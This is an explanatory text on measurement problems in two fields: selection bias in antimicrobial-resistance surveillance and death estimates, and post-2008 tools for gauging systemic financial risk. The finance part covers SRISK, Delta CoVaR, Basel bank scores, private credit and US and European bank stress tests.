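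The International Centre for Antimicrobial Resistance Solutions (ICARS) summarises the other widely quoted result as a rise in resistance in over 40% of the combinations monitored between 2018 and 2023, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. WHO tracked trends for only 16 of its 93 combinations, and it lists increases in seven of those 16, or 44%. The seven involve only four pairs of bacterium and drug, because WHO counts infections of the blood separately from those of the urinary tract and gut. Three of the pairs involve resistance to imipenem, a carbapenem, and the fourth is *Salmonella* resistance to ciprofloxacin.

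These are relative increases. The share of *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections resistant to imipenem grew by 15.3% a year and reached 16.7% in 2023. At that pace, the share would have roughly doubled from about 8% in 2018. Resistance of *E. coli* to third-generation cephalosporins was much more common, at 44.8%, but stable.

### How choosing whom to test changes the answer

In many clinics, doctors treat an infection without testing it and order a culture only if the patient doesn't recover. Patients with resistant infections are the least likely to recover, so laboratory counts overrepresent them. Suppose a district has 1,000 infections, of which 100, or 10%, are resistant, and its clinics culture half of the resistant infections and a tenth of the others. The laboratory receives 50 resistant isolates and 90 susceptible ones, and it correctly reports that 36% of its isolates are resistant.

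The odds of resistance are the ratio of resistant infections to others. The reported odds equal the true odds multiplied by how many times as likely a resistant infection is to be cultured as any other. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and resistant infections are five times as likely to be cultured, so the reported odds are 5 to 9. The table shows what happens when the district changes its testing.

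| Situation | True resistance | Resistant infections cultured | Other infections cultured | Reported resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original testing | 10% | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 36% |
| Twice as many tests, same selection | 10% | 100 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 36% |
| Broader testing | 10% | 50 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 18% |
| Broader testing while resistance doubles | 20% | 100 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 33% |

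Doubling the number of tests does not change the error if clinics keep choosing the same kinds of patients to test. For the same reason, data on 23 million infections can still have selection bias. Culturing more of the ordinary infections does reduce the error, and it halves the reported rate without any change in the bacteria. In the last row, resistance doubles but the reported rate is still slightly below the original 36%, so a health ministry might think resistance is falling when it is rising.

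The original district also undercounts, finding only 50 of its 100 resistant infections, so its reported percentage is too high and its reported incidence is too low. Duplicates bias a percentage in the same way as selective testing, but analysts can remove them from the data, while selective testing leaves them with no results for the infections that were never cultured.

Selective testing in the laboratory can cause the same problem. Technicians often test the newest drugs only on isolates that have already resisted carbapenems, which ECDC warns tends to inflate the percentage resistant. For its 2024 data, ECDC left out EU-wide results for these drugs because data were missing from too many countries.

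### Is resistance really highest where testing is rarest?

Across 95 countries, WHO found that those testing fewer infections per million people tended to report higher resistance in bloodstream infections. The correlation was −0.74, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because in countries with little testing capacity the data often come from a few large referral hospitals, which treat the most severe infections and patients for whom earlier drugs have failed.

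But real differences in resistance would also produce this pattern. Resistance had an almost identical correlation, −0.77, with an index of access to basic health services. Countries with weak health services tend to have poor infection control as well as few laboratories. A shortage of tests can even cause resistance, since doctors who don't know which drug will work may prescribe a broad-spectrum one as a precaution. The two correlations therefore can't show how much of the gap is bias.

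WHO estimates that 70.7% of *E. coli* bloodstream infections in its African region resist third-generation cephalosporins. By a rough calculation, if resistant infections were five times as likely to be cultured as susceptible ones, as in the example, and WHO had corrected for none of this, the true figure would be about 33%. For the true figure to be 10%, resistant infections would have to be about 22 times as likely to be cultured. Selective culturing could therefore account for a large part of the reported level, but it would have to be extreme for resistance in the region to be rare.

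WHO tries to correct for the bias with statistical models that adjust for patients' age and sex and for each country's surveillance coverage, the number of infections reported relative to population. Knight, in *WHO’s 2025 GLASS Report*, explains that the models estimate how resistance varies with coverage and then predict what it would be if coverage were higher. If countries with ten times the coverage typically report much less resistance, the models lower their estimate for a country that tests few people.

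This correction can be too large or too small. Countries that test widely also tend to be richer, so a model that attributes the whole difference to testing may remove some real resistance from the estimates for poor countries. Coverage also measures how many infections laboratories test, not which ones. The model would assign the same coverage to two countries that test equally often, even if one tests in a mixture of clinics and the other only in referral hospitals. WHO says that its estimates give "a reliable picture" but warns that global estimates remain vulnerable to bias from uneven reporting. Knight, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, is more cautious and thinks the models "somewhat" capture these biases. That caution seems right for countries with little data, where the estimate depends most on the model.

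Published studies provide only a limited check on the GLASS data. A team led from OUCRU (2025), an Oxford University research unit in Asia, compared the two and found that the studies often reported even higher resistance. WHO attributes this to the studies' reliance on large referral hospitals. Unlike Keeling's records from Mauna Loa and the California pier, the two sources probably share the same main bias, so their agreement adds little evidence.

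Trends in reported resistance are better evidence than levels. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of bloodstream infections with test results per million people rose by a median of 20% a year. Wider testing normally brings in more ordinary infections and lowers the reported percentage that are resistant, as in the third row of the table. Knight argues that an increase despite wider testing suggests a real rise, unless alarm about a particular resistant strain has led doctors to look for it. The steep rise of imipenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* is difficult to attribute to changes in testing, even though its exact level is uncertain in many countries.

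The bias would disappear if clinics took cultures from every patient with a given set of symptoms, or from a random sample of them, because resistant infections would be no more likely than others to reach the laboratory. Few places have the equipment to do this. According to WHO, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa are designated to test for bacteria, and only 18% of those have automated systems for susceptibility tests, or about one in 430 of all clinical laboratories in the region.

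### From resistant infections to deaths

EARS-Net and GLASS count infections. Researchers estimate deaths with models, because doctors seldom record resistance on death certificates and many countries don't register most deaths. The best-known estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, which published them in the *Lancet* in 2022 and 2024.

The GRAM project starts with deaths that involve an infection and divides them by type of infection and then by bacterium. It then estimates what share of those bacteria are resistant and how much resistance raises the risk of death, and reports two totals. Deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would have been avoided if the person had not had the resistant infection. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are the smaller number that would have been avoided if the same infection had been treatable with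 the usual drugs.

The 2022 study estimated 4.95 million associated deaths and 1.27 million attributable deaths (range 0.91 to 1.71 million) for 2019. The 2024 study estimated 4.71 million associated and 1.14 million attributable deaths for 2021. The lower figures don't by themselves show an improvement, because the later study used more data and revised methods. The 2024 study also forecast 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050.

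Estimates of deaths from resistance depend heavily on which infections are tested. Suppose 600 people in a country die of *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections in a year, and resistance makes such an infection 1.5 times as likely to kill. If 10% of the infections are resistant, about 86 of the deaths are associated with resistance and 29 are attributable to it. If the modellers instead use the 36% that selective testing would give, the estimates roughly triple, to 273 and 91, even though the same number of people died.

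GRAM's researchers listed the shortage of data from low- and middle-income countries as a major limitation and acknowledged that routine laboratory records may over-represent patients whose treatment has failed. Their 2022 study found the highest death rate in western sub-Saharan Africa, at about 27 attributable deaths per 100,000 people, but few laboratory data were available there to test that estimate. Because so few African laboratories can do the tests, Knight asks of GLASS, "do we really know the burden?" The doubt is greater for deaths, because those figures depend on several further estimates.

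The main argument for modelling anyway is that countries with the fewest laboratories would show almost no confirmed deaths, and governments might mistake that for good news. This is a strong reason to publish an estimate, but it does little to justify treating the estimate as a measurement. GRAM's figures are good evidence that resistance kills a very large number of people, but much weaker evidence for ranking poorly measured countries or judging whether a policy worked within a few years. Even in Europe, where there are far more data, ECDC's figure of more than 35,000 deaths a year is a model estimate that uses data from 2020.

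### Paying for other countries' laboratories

Much of the new surveillance in poorer countries has depended on foreign aid. The British government launched the Fleming Fund in 2015 and gave it £265 million to strengthen laboratories and reporting in Africa and Asia. The fund also helped pay for the GRAM research. In July 2025 the government said it would end the funding as part of wider cuts to overseas aid. Earlier that year, the United States had dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which also supported laboratory work on resistance.

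The 2025 GLASS report ends with data for 2023, so the growth to 104 reporting countries came before these cuts. WHO now wants countries to pay for their surveillance mainly from their own budgets, with help from international funds, but the countries with the most limited data are often among the least able to pay.

Wealthier systems have gaps too. The United Kingdom's data dropped out of EARS-Net from 2020, after the country left the EU. France did not submit some of its detailed results for 2023, and ECDC filled the gap by interpolating between 2022 and 2024. Interpolation is reasonable for one missing year with good data before and after it, but it is of little use when a country's laboratories stop reporting permanently.

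Lost funding could also make resistance appear to rise. If a country keeps testing in its largest hospitals but stops elsewhere, its samples will again come mostly from the sickest patients. In the example above, returning from broad to selective testing would raise the reported rate from 18% to 36% with no change in the bacteria. ECDC checks for such errors by recalculating trends using only the laboratories that reported in all five years, but this is possible only if enough of a country's laboratories keep reporting.

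## How did regulators try to measure risk across the whole financial system after 2008?

Bank supervisors can require every bank they oversee to report, a power that people who count resistant infections mostly lack. Before 2008, those reports described one bank at a time and revealed little about what financial firms owed one another. Much lending also took place outside banks, where no single agency was responsible. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, officials could not quickly tell who would lose money. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue the same week. It had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities for many of the world's largest banks, so its failure would have hurt all of them at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) records the view that gaps and silos among US regulators hampered their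 response as the crisis built up.

### New bodies, and one code for each firm

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the crisis, created two bodies to monitor the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the heads of the financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It can designate a nonbank company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the Treasury, collects and analyses data for the council and can subpoena the data it needs.

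The European Systemic Risk Board, chaired by the president of the European Central Bank, began work in 2011. It can send warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators, but it cannot give orders to banks. Those who receive a recommendation must either act on it or explain why they haven't.

Many of the exposures missing from regulators' data crossed borders. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies backed 20 recommendations for closing gaps in financial data. The International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, had drawn them up. The recommendations included reports in a common format on the largest banks' exposures to one another and better statistics on lending outside the banking system.

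Adding up exposures also requires knowing when two records refer to the same company. One bank may list a borrower under its full name while another uses an abbreviation, and a large group may have thousands of subsidiaries. The *legal entity identifier*, which the G20 endorsed after the crisis, is a unique 20-character code for each company or fund. Issuers had assigned about 3.08 million codes by 2025, up from 1.97 million in 2021, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The code makes records easy to match, but only for loans that have been reported.

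### SRISK: how much capital a crash would leave missing

A bank's *capital ratio* is its loss-absorbing funds as a share of its assets. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk, so that a government bond counts for less than a business loan. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, use a simpler, unweighted ratio to estimate how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

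SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

- D is the firm's debt, as its accounts record it.
- W is the market value of its equity, or the share price times the number of shares.
- k is the capital ratio a sound firm should keep, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8%.
- LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the share of its equity value that the firm would probably lose if the market fell by more than 10% in a month.

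A firm with $900 billion of debt and $100 billion of equity has assets worth $1,000 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of its assets, it needs $80 billion and has $20 billion to spare. If LRMES is 40%, a crash cuts its equity to $60 billion while its debt stays at $900 billion. Its assets are then worth $960 billion, so it needs $76.8 billion of capital and is short by $16.8 billion. The formula gives the same answer, in billions of dollars: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.60 × 100 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8.

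To estimate a firm's long-run marginal expected shortfall (LRMES), Brownlees and Engle fit a statistical model to past share prices and simulate many possible months. They then average the firm's losses in the months when the market falls by more than 10%. To measure risk across the system, they add up firms' capital shortfalls and ignore the surpluses, because healthy firms are unlikely to pass spare capital to failing ones in a crisis.

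Anyone can calculate SRISK from public information, but it leaves out commitments that don't appear on a firm's balance sheet. This is a serious omission because banks had financed many mortgage securities through separate vehicles before 2008.

### Delta CoVaR: how much worse the system does when one firm is in trouble

*Value at risk* is the loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, for example in one week out of 100. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one firm is in a particular condition. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, compare the system's value at risk when the firm is in distress with its value at risk when the firm is in its median state. The difference is called delta CoVaR (ΔCoVaR).

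Suppose the financial system's one-in-100 weekly loss is 4% of its value when a certain bank is having a typical week, and 9% when that bank has its own one-in-100 loss. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 5 percentage points. ΔCoVaR measures correlation, so it doesn't show that the bank caused the extra losses. A small bank whose shares fall whenever everyone else's do could have a high ΔCoVaR even if its failure would hurt hardly anyone.

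### A score for the largest banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, avoids share prices altogether. Since 2011 it has scored the world's largest banks on five categories with equal weight. For each category, it divides a bank's amount by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A made-up bank might score as follows:

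| Category | What it covers | Bank's share of the total | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 4% | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms | 3% | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody and other services that customers would struggle to replace | 5% | 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 6% | 600 |
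| Overall score | Average of the five | | 400 |

Banks that score 130 or more count as globally important and must hold extra capital, which for a score of 400 equals 2% of risk-weighted assets. This gives banks a motive to shrink the figures that determine their score before the year-end reporting date.

The score is a share of a total, so it shows which banks matter most but not whether the hazard is growing. If every bank in the sample doubled its lending, its derivatives and its debts to the others, every score would stay the same. The score also doesn't estimate how likely a bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was in the lowest group of globally important banks when it needed a rescue in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure that month led US authorities to protect even its uninsured depositors, was not on the list.

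### Would the measures have picked out the right firms?

Brownlees and Engle calculated that the firms contributing most to SRISK in early 2005 included the mortgage financiers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, along with Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Within four years, the government had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, JP Morgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman had gone bankrupt and Morgan Stanley had needed government support. These firms ranked high largely because they had borrowed heavily and their shares tended to swing more than the market. But Citigroup and AIG, which later received two of the largest rescues, looked adequately capitalised until July 2007.

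The measure was much worse at showing when danger was growing. Total SRISK for large US firms stayed close to $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, the last two and a half years of the boom. It then quadrupled in about six months and peaked near $800 billion in September 2008.

Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK predicted which of 95 firms would need support from the Federal Reserve, and how much. By a rough measure of fit, a model using each firm's industry, size, volatility and recent fall in share price explained 18.2% of the variation, and adding SRISK raised this to 21.5%. But the test used data from March 2008, when the crisis was well under way, so it provides little evidence about whether SRISK gives early warning.

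Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the values observed during the crisis. The people who devised the measures produced both sets of results. They used only the data available at each date, but they chose and refined their formulas after seeing which firms had failed.

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt found in 2015 that many systemic risk measures do little to predict severe economic downturns. Brownlees and Engle reply that the study did not include SRISK and that its US data, from 1946 to 2011, contain only a few financial crises. The second point is fair, but with so few crises to learn from, nobody can firmly establish that any measure works, including SRISK.

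### Calm readings in a boom

Market-based measures tend to show the least risk when people are taking the most. High share prices make a firm appear well capitalised, and steady prices make a large loss appear unlikely. The table applies the SRISK formula to the same firm, with debt of 900 throughout.

| Market conditions | Equity (W) | Expected loss in a crash (LRMES) | Capital after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
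| Boom | 150 | 20% | 38.4 to spare |
| Ordinary | 100 | 40% | 16.8 short |
| Panic | 50 | 60% | 53.6 short |

During the boom, the firm could increase its debt from 900 to 1,380, or by 53%, before SRISK rose above zero. Theory suggests that firms do use calm periods this way. *Tackling the Volatility Paradox* is named after the prediction it sets out to address, that financial fragility builds up when volatility is low.

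Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on stock market data with little checking against firms' accounts, and they propose a measure based on financial statements instead. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2020) point out a separate problem: capital surpluses in some simulated crashes cancel shortfalls in others. If half the crashes leave a firm 20 short and the other half leave it with 30 to spare, the average is a surplus of 5, and SRISK is zero. Counting the surpluses as zero gives an expected shortfall of 10.

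Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's blog, explained early on that capital rules based on current risk estimates would be strict in a crisis and lax in a boom. The proposed solution, forward ΔCoVaR, first estimates how ΔCoVaR has changed over time for publicly traded banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies. It then relates those values to the firms' earlier characteristics, such as leverage (borrowing relative to their own funds), size and reliance on short-term debt to fund long-term assets. Applying that relationship to firms' current characteristics gives a forecast, so a firm that borrows heavily in a boom can get a worse reading even while its share price is stable.

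This answers the objection well because it shifts attention from current prices to the causes of fragility. But it works only if the next crisis resembles earlier ones closely enough for the old relationship to hold.

### Why authorities publish dashboards

No single number has become the accepted measure of systemic risk, partly because different measures rank firms differently. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK's rankings were only modestly correlated with those of most alternatives. They also cite a comparison with US stress tests, in which SRISK agreed well with the regulators' shortfalls as a share of total assets but not as a share of risk-weighted assets, so the choice of denominator changed which banks looked dangerous.

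The measures also reflect different ways trouble can spread. A bank may fail because it has lost too much money, or because depositors withdraw their funds before it can sell its assets. Several small funds with the same investments can do as much damage as one large bank if they all sell at once. A combined index would need a weight for each of these dangers, and there have been too few crises to estimate the weights.

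Authorities publish many indicators side by side. The US Office of Financial Research maintains separate monitors for money market funds, short-term funding, hedge funds, large banks and general financial stress. A dashboard can also show slow-moving measures of borrowing, such as the gap between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend, alongside prices that change every day.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, shows how mixed the readings can be. Government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and hedge funds were still borrowing heavily by historical standards, although one measure of it had fallen since July. Trading costs for British government bonds were within their normal range. The committee responsible for the report judged the UK financial system resilient but saw a greater risk that several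 weaknesses would cause trouble at the same time. It singled out the financing of AI companies as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

A reader couldn't derive that conclusion from the indicators alone, because the committee had to judge how much each one mattered. A dashboard represents the evidence more accurately than a single index would, but it sets no threshold for action, and an official who prefers not to act can usually find a reassuring indicator on it.

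### A wider mandate and a smaller staff

In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) would broaden its idea of financial stability. The council would also examine whether regulation weakens growth, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial stability council to focus on regulatory burden, economic security* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026) describes the new approach as more "hands off", with a narrower annual report and smaller budgets for FSOC and the Office of Financial Research.

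Bessent argues that growth raises household incomes, which strengthens families' finances and makes defaults less likely. The Congressional Research Service accepts that this can happen, and that badly designed rules can push risk into less regulated markets. But it points out that rapid growth came before both the 1929 crash and the 2008 crisis, and that a bubble makes households and businesses look wealthier than they are. A council that judges stability by growth may therefore be reassured by inflated asset prices, which also lower SRISK in a boom.

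FSOC had rarely used its strongest power even before this change. No non-bank company has received a new designation in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and the last designated firms lost the label during the first Trump administration. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the responsible committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it was not considering any company. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks and suggested changing the charter. In March 2026 FSOC proposed guidance that would focus on risky activities before individual firms, and it was still finalizing the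 guidance in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

The cuts at the Office of Financial Research are much larger. Its figures show that staffing fell 62%, from the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 to 72 in fiscal 2026. The office spent $119.1 million in fiscal 2024 and expects to spend $62.0 million in fiscal 2027. Fees on large financial companies pay for the office, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit (Government Executive, 2026).

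OFR reports that in fiscal 2025 it updated 99% of its monitors and answered all of the council's research requests on time. Those results mostly predate the layoffs, and they measure punctuality, not whether anyone looked for new dangers. The office also shut down a platform it had built for all the council's agencies to analyse data together, which was one remedy for the silos that separated agencies in 2008.

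The office recently began collecting data on a large part of the market for repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities. Regulators could already observe about $7 trillion of repos, and with the new data they can observe over $5 trillion more.

### Loans that few people can count

*Private credit* consists mainly of loans that investment funds, rather than banks, make to small and mid-sized companies. The US market exceeded $1.6 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the OFR study *Measuring Counterparty Exposures to Private Credit* (Berg and Lee, 2026). Most of these funds have no share price, so neither SRISK nor ΔCoVaR can cover them directly.

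Banks and other firms lend to private credit funds and could lose money if the funds fail. Berg and Lee list earlier estimates of that lending, which range from $95 billion to $525 billion. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and groups of lenders, but the underlying records are also poor. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its confidential reporting form for private funds in 2011, the form had no category for private credit. Berg and Lee had to find the funds by searching for keywords, consulting commercial databases and reading pension funds' annual reports by hand.

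The search showed that the commercial databases had a selection bias. They were missing some of the largest funds, probably because well-known funds have less need to advertise there. Lending to business development companies, a type of private credit fund open to ordinary investors, was also hard to trace because many of these companies borrow through separate entities with unrelated names.

Private funds reported borrowing about $215 billion, but the gap between their total and net assets suggested they could have borrowed as much as $345 billion. Berg and Lee add $195 billion for business development companies and estimate total lending at $410 billion to $540 billion.

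The same study gives some reasons for calm. The median private fund had almost no debt, with assets only 1.04 times its investors' money. The largest US banks had promised $123 billion to private credit and had more than $1.6 trillion of core capital. Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2026) likewise conclude in *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* that private credit funds do not currently have the kind of balance sheets that have made banks fragile.

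The median is a poor guide to the funds with the most debt, however. The most indebted 5% had about $100 billion of assets and only $19 billion of investors' money. Trouble could also reach investors who have promised the funds about $300 billion that the funds have not yet collected. If the funds demanded it in a crisis, pension funds and insurers might have to sell shares and bonds to pay. On the available evidence, private credit does not look like the banking system of 2007, but regulators can't be nearly as sure of that as they could be about banks.

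Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook took a similar view in October 2026, as Volkova reports in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (2026). Cook saw no additional risk to the system at the moment but wanted more information about the market. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) now provide some of that information, with three new categories of lender and data on private credit going back to 2012. But the Federal Reserve's analysis of the market, published in August (2026), still relied partly on commercial databases, and its figures for private debt funds ended in September 2025.

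## How does a bank stress test work, and what have the tests caught and missed?

A stress test depends less than SRISK on how calm markets are, because supervisors choose the bad conditions and calculate what each bank would lose under them. Supervisors can also use detailed loan records that outside investors never see.

### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The US test applies to banking groups with assets of $100 billion or more, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Federal Reserve first writes a scenario that sets the path of unemployment, property prices, interest rates and other variables over nine quarters. Unemployment in the scenario always rises to at least 10%, so the test is harsher when the economy is strong. If the actual rate is 4%, the scenario adds six percentage points, but in a slump with 7% unemployment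 it may add only three.

The banks then give the Fed data on their loans, securities and income, which the Fed uses in its own models. For many kinds of loan, the expected loss is the amount owed, times the chance of default, times the share the bank would fail to recover after a default. If customers owe $50 billion on credit cards, 25% of that debt defaults, and the bank recovers 20% of the defaulted amount, the loss is $50 billion × 0.25 × 0.80 = $10 billion. Other models project revenue and expenses, because a bank keeps earning during a recession and can use the money to cover losses.

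For each quarter, the Fed divides the bank's common equity, which is mostly its shareholders' money, by its risk-weighted assets. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the weighting counts US Treasury bonds at 0% of their value, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%.

A bank's *stress capital buffer* equals the largest projected fall in this capital ratio plus four quarters of dividends, and is never less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the eight US banks on the global list must also hold their surcharge. Banks that fall short face limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

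Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity. In the scenario, it loses $10 billion on credit cards, $12 billion on business loans and $6 billion on property loans. The table leaves out taxes and holds risk-weighted assets constant.

| Item, up to the worst quarter | Billions of dollars | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | 60 | 12.0% |
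| Loan losses | −28 | −5.6% |
| Losses on trading and securities | −6 | −1.2% |
| Revenue after expenses | +20 | +4.0% |
| Capital at the lowest point | 46 | 9.2% |

The ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points. If the bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends over a year, or 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.2% and its total requirement is 7.7%, or $38.5 billion. A bank with $60 billion in capital exceeds that requirement by $21.5 billion.

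Projected revenue affects the result as much as projected losses do. If the models projected $25 billion of revenue instead of $20 billion, the ratio would fall by only 1.8 points, even though the bank's loans would be just as bad. The buffer would then drop to its 2.5% floor.

### What the 2009 test found

US supervisors first tested all the largest banks together during the financial crisis. They announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program in February 2009 and published its results on May 7. The program covered 19 banking groups that held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system.

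Ordinary examinations covered one bank at a time, focused on its current condition and stayed confidential. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) describes how the 2009 stress test differed. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists applied the same assumptions to every bank at the same time, and could use one bank's figures to challenge an implausible estimate from another. They also published their methods and each bank's result.

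In the adverse scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell another 22% and unemployment rose to 8.9%. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value, more than US banks' loans lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Revenue and existing reserves would cover about $363 billion of the losses.

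Each firm had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. Ten firms fell short and, based on their balance sheets at the end of 2008, needed another $185 billion. By May 2009, asset sales, changes to existing securities and good first-quarter earnings had covered $110 billion of that, leaving about $75 billion to raise.

All 19 firms had met the regulatory minimums at the end of 2008, many by a wide margin. Nearly all also had enough *tier 1 capital*, which includes common equity and some preferred shares. But the test found that ten had too little common equity, which absorbs losses first, a weakness that the usual capital ratios did not show.

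The ten firms had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. By November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009). *Why 2009 US stress tests worked* (2011) reports that all but one raised the money privately.

The supervisors' "more adverse" scenario proved too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than they had assumed. The economy, however, shrank by less than the scenario assumed.

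### Did information or public money calm investors?

Peristiani and colleagues tried to find out what investors had learned from the test. An *event study* compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict. They compared nine publicly traded banks that turned out to be short of capital with nine that did not. (The tenth firm with a shortfall had no publicly traded shares.)

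Investors had largely worked out which banks were weak. Morgan (2011) points out in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* that the weaker banks' share prices had diverged sharply from the others' before anyone announced a test. But investors did not know how large the capital shortfalls were. When the results were published, the weaker banks' shares rose on average, probably because investors had feared worse. Among banks with similar expected shortfalls, those with larger announced shortfalls had lower returns.

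The rival explanation is that public money calmed the market. The Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough from investors. The economist Anil Kashyap argued in 2011 that the US test succeeded because it forced banks to raise a lot of capital, and he noted that the government was ready to provide it.

Some of the event study's own results support this view. Between February 23 and 25, the Treasury explained the terms for providing capital, and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that the results would not lead to nationalisation. The weaker banks' shares rose, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell sharply. Nobody had yet published anything new about the banks' loans, so investors must have been reacting to how the government would treat the banks.

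The study can't show how much each factor contributed. It covers only 18 banks and uses each bank's share price movements over those three days in February to estimate the shortfall investors expected. The researchers also worked for the New York Fed, part of the system that ran the test.

The two explanations also depend on each other. If nobody can fill a large shortfall, announcing it may start a run, so the supervisor has a reason to find a small one. The Treasury's promise made it safer to publish bad news, and the published figures gave investors an idea of how much money the banks might need.

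Later US tests took place without a panic or a new rescue program, so they give better evidence about the effect of information alone. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) found that these tests inform investors. It also explains that a standard event study can miss the effect because the average share price may hardly move if good news lifts some banks' shares and bad news lowers others'. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) compared how different asset prices reacted and concluded that investors learn about banks' resilience as well as their future dividends.

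### Europe's tests and the failure of Dexia

European supervisors published stress test results in July 2010 and July 2011. They tested far more banks than US supervisors had and found a far smaller capital shortfall.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Capital to raise | Ratio required after stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | 4% common equity, 6% tier 1 |
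| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | 6% tier 1 |
| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | 5% core tier 1 |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed their 2010 stress tests. By the end of that November, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of losses in its banks.

The new European Banking Authority ran the 2011 test with a stricter definition of capital. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark. That October, the Belgian government bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

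Dexia would have passed even if the pass mark had been raised to 10%. The test missed the bank's weakness partly because the scenario included a recession but no default by a European government. The test also measured only whether banks had enough capital, not whether they could keep borrowing. Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term debt, and lenders stopped renewing that debt when they became worried about its holdings of southern European government bonds.

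The tests also mishandled government bonds. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital, €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €20 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero. If the bonds trade at 80% of their face value, selling them would cost the bank €4 billion and cut its capital ratio from 10% to 6%. But if the bank says it will hold them until they mature, it can leave the fall in price out of its accounts, and the ratio stays at 10%.

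The 2010 test applied market losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, but banks held most of their government bonds in other accounts. In 2011 banks also had to allow for possible defaults on the rest, but the resulting losses were much smaller than market prices implied. That October, European leaders agreed that private investors should give up half the face value of their Greek bonds.

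Better assumptions would not have settled who would pay to recapitalise weak banks. Each European government was responsible for its own banks, and several governments were in financial trouble themselves. The euro area's rescue fund gained the power to finance bank recapitalisations in countries outside a full rescue program only in October 2011. Kashyap blamed the failure of the 2010 test on the lack of any requirement to recapitalise.

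In December 2011 the European Banking Authority published a new calculation of banks' capital shortfall, which valued government bonds at market prices and required a capital ratio of 9%. The shortfall was about €115 billion, up from €2.5 billion in July. Part of the increase came from the higher required ratio, so the two figures don't show how much came from revaluing the bonds.

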